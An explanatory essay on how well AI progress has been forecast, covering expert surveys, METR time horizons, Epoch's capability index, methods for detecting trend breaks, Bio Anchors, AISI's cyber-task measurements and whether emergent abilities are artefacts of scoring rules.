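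Most of the panel's forecasts run to 2030 or 2040, but early evidence suggests that its forecasts about difficult mathematics and programming were too low. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, based on results published after the survey closed, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In an earlier round, only 23% of the experts expected FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to be saturated by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems.

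Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel has since forecast METR's time horizon as well. Those forecasts would be as hard to score as Cotra's if the horizons were very long.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some of the best-known overestimates concern driving. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, self-driving cars from all companies made 0.27% of rideshare trips in the United States. The institute's median expert still expects that share to grow rapidly, reaching 20% by the end of 2030, a decade after Musk's date.

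Predictions about jobs have failed in a similar way. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train them. Hinton later said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Statements like these are weak evidence about experts as a group. They come without ranges, journalists remember the boldest ones, and Musk had a financial interest in his because he was selling the cars. The same objection applies to famous underestimates. For example, Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose impression was once that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away.

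METR's 2025 trial with software developers provides much better evidence, because the participants gave numerical forecasts and METR measured the outcome. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use them. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

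Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. People can misjudge AI's effect on their own work while they are doing it, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask employees how much time AI saves them. The trial covered a small group using early-2025 tools on code they already knew, and its result may not hold for newer tools. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog notes that METR considers its later developer study too confounded to measure the effect cleanly, although interviews and the developers' behaviour suggest a larger benefit in early 2026.

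### Benchmark trends and real research work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam extends this doubt from individual users to the main trend in AI forecasting. Naam gives figures for the gap between projections of METR's time horizon and real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. For OpenAI, Naam estimates 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

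Forecasters often estimate a new model's horizon from its ECI, using the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points. Naam calculates that this method gives projections 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high by the same comparison.

Naam acknowledges that the forecasters have a partial answer. METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and it had already estimated that someone who knows the particular field might work up to ten times faster. *AI 2027* used METR's definition and warned that real work could differ. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference reduces the gap with OpenAI's figure from a factor of 33 to about three.

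Grading could account for the rest of the gap. METR's automated tests accept some code that a project's maintainers would reject. According to the same commenter on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon fell by another factor of six, from about 50 minutes to about 8, when maintainers did the grading. The two corrections may overlap, and they come from different tasks and models, but together they could explain the gap without any error in METR's curve.

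A constant gap would also matter less than it seems, because it would only delay the projected capability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be about 20 months behind the projection if horizons double every four months, and about 35 months behind if they double every seven.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than either projection. If that continues, the projections are wrong about the rate of growth as well as the level. But four months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over messier work as the models improve, the success rate at each task length can stay flat or fall. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would remove this problem.

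METR, by contrast, found a speedup at Anthropic. Naam objects to the redactions in METR's report and adds that the company was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis addresses the cause of the speedup more than whether it happened. The two sides also measure different things, since Anthropic's index combines test results and Naam counts completed work.

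### Do experts always underestimate?

Taken literally, the claim is false. Forecasters expected too much of image recognition in 2022 and of SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and the developers in METR's study expected too much of their tools. Steinhardt's second MATH forecast was slightly too high.

Whether forecasts of AI progress usually turn out too low depends on the years examined. Open Philanthropy (2023), in a study of the accuracy of AI forecasts on Metaculus, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred. Most of the famous underestimates came in the next two years, so a forecaster who corrected for that bias in mid-2021 would have made their next forecasts worse.

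Informed people were still underestimating some AI capabilities in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports that two successive generations of models, Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6, exceeded his expectations. An occasional surprise is normal, but two in a row, the second after he had already adjusted his views, suggest that he had not adjusted them enough. His conclusion is about software tasks whose results are easy to check, while Naam's evidence is about messier tasks.

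Experts have moved their expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, both earlier and later. FutureSearch, which tracked these forecasts, found that most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Over the next year, most changes were to later dates. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier again. If experts knew that they always underestimated progress, they would keep moving their dates earlier until the bias disappeared. These revisions don't prove anyone right, since AGI hasn't arrived, but they don't look like the revisions of people who are wrong in only one direction.

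The format of a question can also produce a bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A prediction that an event will happen within a year can fail only if the event doesn't happen in time, and an important development that nobody put on the list never counts as a failure. Such lists are therefore good at detecting overestimates but detect almost no underestimates, while a question about a benchmark score can detect both.

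Whether forecasts were too low or too high seems to depend more on the subject of the question than on whether it concerned a benchmark or an effect in the real world. Forecasts were too low for language, mathematics and revenue, and too high for driving, robots and time saved at work. Revenue is a real-world measure, yet it was what the AI Digest respondents underestimated most. The subjects with forecasts that were too high include physical tasks and tasks that depend on what people already know about their own projects, both of which are hard to turn into tests that a computer can grade. This pattern rests on a few dozen questions, many of which people remember because the forecasts failed, so it could change as the expert panel's questions are resolved.

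### How wording changes a forecast

Experts' answers also depend heavily on exactly what they are asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. A forecast might therefore look far too cautious under one wording and reasonable under the other.

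One of the first questions the institute put to its expert panel described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

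Those are different quantities. Suppose one expert is sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. If the second expert reports the average share they expect, both answer 23%, though only the second thinks most of the panel might call progress rapid.

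After readers pointed this out, the institute changed its description in December 2025. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A researcher there still defended the design, because a future panel vote gives the question a definite answer and lets the institute reward accuracy.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs of up to eight hours. The instructions were to choose the scenario that fitted best, so "slow" also covered a world with almost no progress. An expert who expected AI to stall and one who expected steady improvement could therefore give the same answer, and a majority for "slow" in 2030 will not show which of them was right.

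Summaries of forecasts can cause disputes even when the question is clear. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that this summary differs greatly from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Even so, anyone scoring such forecasts later will need the full question rather than the headline.

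### Sound premises and a wrong date

A forecast can also fail because one number in an otherwise good argument is wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" (Bio Anchors) gave a central estimate in the 2050s for when AI developers would be able to afford enough computing to train a transformative AI system. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the report was right about most of what its critics attacked, including the importance of computing power, but that its date was about twenty years too late.

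Cotra made several guesses at how much computation the training would take, for example by comparing AI systems with the human brain, and averaged them. She then asked how quickly developers would get there. What matters is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the calculation is:

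years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Bio Anchors and a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on companies' willingness to spend and on the falling price of computation, but she had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had assumed that training methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0.

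An error in the rate of algorithmic progress alone can move a forecast by six years, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a transformative system needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, and physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data. If algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year, developers reach the target in under 12 years, around 2032. At Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, they need almost 18 years and reach it around 2038.

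Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress towards a transformative system would probably be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined problem. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall and the study itself for the rest. Later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than on hard ones. Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra's warning that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

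Two years later, the Persuasion Tournament's participants also underestimated algorithmic progress. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' range corresponds to improvement by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch AI's range is 1.6 to 4.5. They also underestimated growth in training spending, a mistake Cotra had avoided. They expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Forecasters who underestimate both spending and algorithmic progress will naturally be surprised by what models can do.

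It is too early to call Cotra's date a forecast miss, because the 2050s haven't arrived. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Astral Codex Ten no longer finds the original date plausible. Yet in 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, the median expert's date was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The date is still in dispute, but forecasters could check Cotra's assumption about algorithms within five years, and it was clearly too low.

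## Telling a break in the trend from noise

Most gains in AI capability had no dated forecast, but where a benchmark or index has a series of earlier results, an analyst can extrapolate them to get a baseline forecast. A result far outside that forecast may mark a trend break, which is a change in the level or slope of the series too large to be noise. Deciding how far is enough is difficult because AI series are short and people usually start looking for a break after a result has surprised them.

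### Extending the earlier trend

The analyst first chooses a scale on which the earlier results lie roughly on a straight line. The ECI's trend is fairly straight without any transformation. METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so analysts plot its logarithm.

The next step is to fit the earlier trend, usually to the models that set a record when released. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, six models set records between March 2022 and May 2024, from GPT-3.5 at 118.6 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3. The best-fitting line through their scores rises 4.5 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line reaches 130.7 at that date, and o1-preview scored 135.2.

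Whether a gap of 4.5 points is large depends on how much the earlier models scattered around the line. The standard formula for a prediction interval takes this into account:

interval = prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the earlier results from the line, n is their number, x is the date of the new model, and x̄ is the average of the earlier dates xᵢ. The 1 under the root accounts for scatter in the new result. The other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as the forecast extends further ahead. The multiplier t depends on the chosen probability and the number of earlier results, and is 1.53 for an 80% interval based on six earlier results.

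For September 2024 this gives an 80% interval from 126.8 to 134.7 and a 95% interval from 123.6 to 137.9. The o1-preview score is just outside the 80% interval and well inside the 95% interval, so it was only a mild surprise. Starting the series a few months earlier, in December 2021, adds three more records. The slope then rises to 8.3 points a year, the scatter grows, and the 80% interval widens to 126.0–139.7, with the o1-preview score well inside it.

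The next record came in December 2024, when the full o1 model scored 142.3. This is above the 95% interval from the six records and slightly above the 80% interval from the nine. Waiting three months gave much better evidence of a break than judging o1-preview on the day of its release.

The last step is to ask what kind of change it was. A common model adds two terms to the earlier line:

score = a + b × date + c × after + d × after × (date − break date)

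The variable "after" is 0 before the break date and 1 from then on. The first two terms are the old trend, c is the change in level, and d is the change in slope. A change in level is a one-off gain, after which progress continues at its old rate. A change in slope matters more to a forecaster because the gap from the old trend keeps widening. You can't tell from one new model which has happened.

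### Jumps measured in years

People also want to know how big a jump was. AI Impacts studied many technologies to learn how often progress comes in jumps, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* states the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump in years = (new result − last result) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last result

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as having jumped.

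The researchers used judgement to choose the earlier trend, normally a straight line or an exponential curve. They treated two jumps in a row, but not a single jump, as the start of a faster trend. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. A new point is bound to miss any line drawn through sparse or erratic data, so many large jumps failed this test.

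AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, only 20 of which were robust. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. On average, 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of more than a century. AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

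Some of the jumps marked the start of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Other jumps appeared on some measures but not others. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective, at least at first.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, a result often credited with starting the deep learning boom. The AlexNet comparison used only two years of earlier results, so it is weak evidence for or against a jump.

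Ten years is too high a threshold for modern AI, since Epoch AI's series covered only four years, but measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate is still useful. The index rose 3.3 points a year between GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 in June 2024). At that rate, the further 5.2 points to o1-preview would have taken 1.6 years. They took less than three months, so the jump put the index about 1.4 years ahead of the earlier trend.

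That looks impressive, but it depends heavily on which models define the earlier trend.

| Models that define the earlier trend | Earlier rate, points a year | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 16 months |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 10 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3 months |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4 | 3 months |
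| GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2 | 2 months |

The last two rows are the better comparisons, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet never held the record in this table; Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed its score a month earlier. Measurement error matters as much as the choice of models. GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score is at the bottom of that range, the lead in the first row shrinks from 16 months to between two and three. If it is at the top, GPT-4 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there is no upward trend to extend.

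### Choosing the break date afterwards

If an analyst names a break date before seeing the results, an ordinary significance test applies. At the 5% level, the test will falsely detect a break in a steady series about one time in twenty. But if the analyst tries many dates and reports the best, each date is another chance for noise to look like a break. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Tests of nearby dates aren't independent, because moving the break by a week hardly changes the fitted line, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%.

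To test whether a break is significant, the analyst simulates many series that have no break but have the same number of points and the same scatter as the real one. The analyst then searches every series, real and simulated, for the break date that most improves the fit. The real break counts as significant only if it improves the fit more than the best breaks in, say, 95% of the simulated series.

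Epoch AI's best-known result came from a search for the date when the trend changed. It took the 17 models that had set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 break dates. For each date, it fitted two lines that had to meet at the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speedup of about 90%.

Epoch AI compared the bent line with a single straight line using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, and the straight line scored 48.8 and 50.4. The AIC values imply that the bend cut the squared errors by about 42%. If Epoch AI had named April 2024 in advance, noise alone would produce an improvement that large in about one series in 150. Noise would do so more often when the date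 is chosen as the best of 5,000, and the usual penalties for extra parameters don't fully correct for this because they count the date as just one more parameter.

Epoch AI also refitted the lines to 2,000 resampled versions of the data. The bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. Resampling doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, because a series that bends by chance will usually still bend when resampled. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

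Those dates don't quite fit the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused the speedup, because the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, after the whole interval. But Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so its fit could not include a sudden step. If reasoning models brought a step of three points in September, and the slope changed from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year at the same time, the later line extended backwards would cross the earlier one 3 / (15.5 − 8.3) = 0.42 years before the step. A break in September could therefore produce a fitted date of April.

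Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports that reading with a stricter test. The researchers backtested eight types of curve on four series: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They moved the cutoff date forward one result at a time. A curve that bends to follow noise scores badly because it predicts later models less well.

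On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for faster progress than for a sudden break. Real accelerations may be more gradual than a model with one break allows, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already acknowledged on its project page.

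WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results, so the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

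In a later fit, Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15.5. For models without reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. The acceleration in the ECI is therefore well supported, but its exact date and size are uncertain.

### METR's shorter doubling times

METR's time horizon also grew faster after 2024, though estimates of the speedup vary. Using METR's original tasks, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration beginning in October 2024. After METR revised its task suite, a post titled *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, half of METR's original seven. That means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. The 3.5-month figure is a compromise between four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. The seven-month average also includes some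 models from 2024, so comparing the two figures doesn't cleanly separate growth before the speedup from growth after it.

The two measures show jumps at different models. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes, more than twice the previous record, and o1-preview reached only 22 minutes. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each measure puts o1-preview about three weeks behind schedule on METR's tasks but 16 months ahead on the ECI. An analyst who looked only at METR's series would have had no reason to pick September 2024 as a turning point.

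A commenter on the post interpreted the 80% time horizon differently. They thought it had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts), and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. If so, METR's series had a large change in level but no lasting change in slope. Another commenter noted that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had attracted attention, was close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. The post's author wanted more data before accepting this interpretation, since the 50% horizons showed no such slowdown.

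### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Some analysts concluded that the company had made about half a year of progress in that time. In the model's system card, where a developer reports its tests, Anthropic tracked the gain with its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic split its series of scores at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

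The result depends on where the series is split. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress was 1.86 times as fast afterward as before. With the break at Opus 4.6, it was 4.28 times as fast, but the slope after that break depends on a single step between two models released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the second model a month later, that slope would have been about a third lower.

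Measuring the distance from the trend is less fragile. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the line, within the error bars. This shows that not every new Anthropic model had jumped above the trend, but because Opus 4.7 did not set a record, it isn't evidence that the frontier had returned to its old pace.

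The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about rapid AI progress, thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was misplaced. He argued that the model is on trend when judged by the ECI, according to ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). He also objected that METR's headline measure requires only 50% success, and that much of the gain came from symbolic tools (conventional software working alongside the neural network). These two objections concern what the gain means and what caused it. METR applies the same 50% standard to every model, so a low standard can't by itself put one model above the trend.

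Marcus and the analysts who saw a jump could both be right about their own numbers, because Anthropic and Epoch AI have different indexes. Anthropic's covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and shares few results with Epoch AI's public index. A company's models may do especially well on tests that its own staff use every day. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. Naam converted the score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but he used an AI model for the conversion, and at least one older model's score came out wrong.

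METR's data offer a partial check. The doubling time of the 80% horizon since o1-preview is 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The last point in a short series strongly affects the slope, so a model far above the trend would have changed the estimate more. The evidence from the spring of 2026 therefore fits a moderate jump on Anthropic's index and little or no jump on METR's. The case for a lasting change depends mostly on later evidence, including METR's assessment inside Anthropic. Globaia notes that this assessment took its benchmark trend from the same Anthropic index.

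### Cyber tasks in the UK

The clearest departure from trend in 2026 was in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

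That caution is justified because the estimated doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 in a single winter. The baseline is therefore uncertain, which widens the range of results to expect from the next model. AISI tested whether its estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The test did not address uncertainty about the tasks.

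The tasks are the larger problem. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' time estimates for the rest. Only six take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Because the models have saturated the longest tasks, the upper error bars are very large.

The two models come from different companies, so one developer's lucky training run can't explain both results. But the models took the same test, and if those six tasks happen to be easier for AI than their length suggests, both horizons are too high. The two results are therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

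AISI's set-up also holds scores down, because each model may process only 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task, in a simple harness. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks provide some evidence from outside the six tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These results support a real gain in ability, but two simulated networks are too few to establish a new rate of growth.

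### Does capability have a unit?

All these tests assume that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Critics reply that nobody knows whether this is true. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on how the scores are converted into an index. If capability has no natural unit, a finding that it grew twice as fast may reflect only the choice of index.

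Whether a result looks like a break depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. METR's original time-horizon estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Judged by the trend between the first two models, o3 arrived six years early if the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, but less than ten months early if it doubles at a steady rate. AI Impacts had the same problem with the weight of the Royal Navy's largest ships, which jumped several times relative to a linear or exponential trend but never relative to a hyperbolic curve, which keeps getting steeper as it approaches a fixed date.

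The time a task takes a human seems to be a natural unit for measuring AI progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* praises METR's approach because any task can be placed on that scale. But it also points out that METR's tasks are tidy, averaging 3.2 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale with none above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. An hour also may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but hardly anyone believes that ability grew by that much.

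A more specific criticism is that the 2024 acceleration comes partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly for mathematics, programming and reasoning, and their scores tend to rise more steeply with capability than those of older benchmarks. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and its acceleration begins at roughly the point when models could complete most of the short ones. If the tests caused the acceleration in both measures, their agreement is very weak evidence that progress itself sped up. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's.

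A test for surprise needs a scale and a rule, both fixed in advance, that predicted earlier models well. The scale doesn't have to be a natural unit of capability. METR's time horizons had doubled at a steady rate since 2019, so a forecaster in 2024 had good reason to extrapolate the doublings rather than a fixed gain in minutes. If later models fall outside the prediction interval, the forecast has failed, whatever the true unit of capability is. The failure alone doesn't show whether the models or the tests changed.

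Some comparisons also avoid the problem because they use only dates and the order of the scores. In Epoch AI's table, the first model without reasoning to match o1-preview was Gemini 2.0 Pro, in February 2025, so the reasoning approach was about five months ahead of the older one. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that figure as long as the models stay in the same order. The figure is still approximate, because the two scores differ by only 0.1 points and each is uncertain by several points.

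## Sudden jumps produced by the scoring rule

The rule that turns a model's answers into a benchmark score can produce a jump even if the tasks stay the same and the models improve steadily. The main dispute about such jumps concerns "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and large ones have. If these abilities appear without warning, a developer who trains a larger model can't know what it will be able to do. But if the scoring rule makes them look sudden, a finer score would have shown them growing.

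### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They measured size by training computation and by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On a task that tests an emergent ability, models perform at the level of random guessing until they reach a certain size, then perform well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

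The cases came from published results. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. In another case, there is a written record of what researchers had expected. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such change in design.

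Most of the other cases came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. Two of the researchers sorted its 210 tasks by hand, without a fixed threshold for "near random". They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as staying at chance for every model. The other 40 fit none of these groups.

The most often quoted count of emergent abilities is 137, from Wei's list *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list consists of 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from the MMLU exam, seven other tasks and 12 techniques, mostly for prompting, that help only larger models. It is a poor count of separate skills because each exam subject counts as one ability. For 44 of the 51 subjects, the ability first appears in the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The next smaller version had 7 billion parameters and used about one sixty-sixth of the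 computation. With no model in between, a gradual rise would look the same as a sudden one.

Model size alone doesn't determine when an ability appears. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's better training data may be one reason.

### How steady progress can look sudden

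Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. They started from the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. This loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Suppose it follows a power law, and that an answer scores only if all its tokens are correct:

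loss per token = (N / c)^α

p = e^(−loss per token)

exact-match score ≈ p^L

Here N is the number of parameters, c and α are constants with α negative, and L is the number of tokens in the answer. The last line assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

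| Accuracy on each token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy on a ten-token answer from 50% to 70% increases the exact-match score by only 3 percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 90% increases the score by 32. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by two in both cases. Someone who sees only the exact-match scores would think the model learned almost nothing in the first step and a great deal in the second.

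Small tests exaggerate the effect. On 100 questions, a model with 50% accuracy per token has a 91% chance of getting no answer fully right, which makes it look like it has no ability. A model that scores zero on 100 questions could still have a true exact-match rate as high as 3% and an accuracy per token of about 70%.

Gaps between models also exaggerate sudden jumps. Suppose the first model has 50% accuracy per token and each new model halves the loss of the previous one. The exact-match scores of five successive models are then 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%, which rise slowly at first and then fairly steadily. If the developer trains only the first, fourth and fifth models, the score jumps from 0.1% to 42% between the first two it trains.

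Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump for a different reason. A model gets full marks on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can change the mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The result on a single question switches from 0 to 1, but the score on a whole benchmark jumps only if models pass the threshold on many questions at about the same size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the benchmark score rises gradually.

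### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

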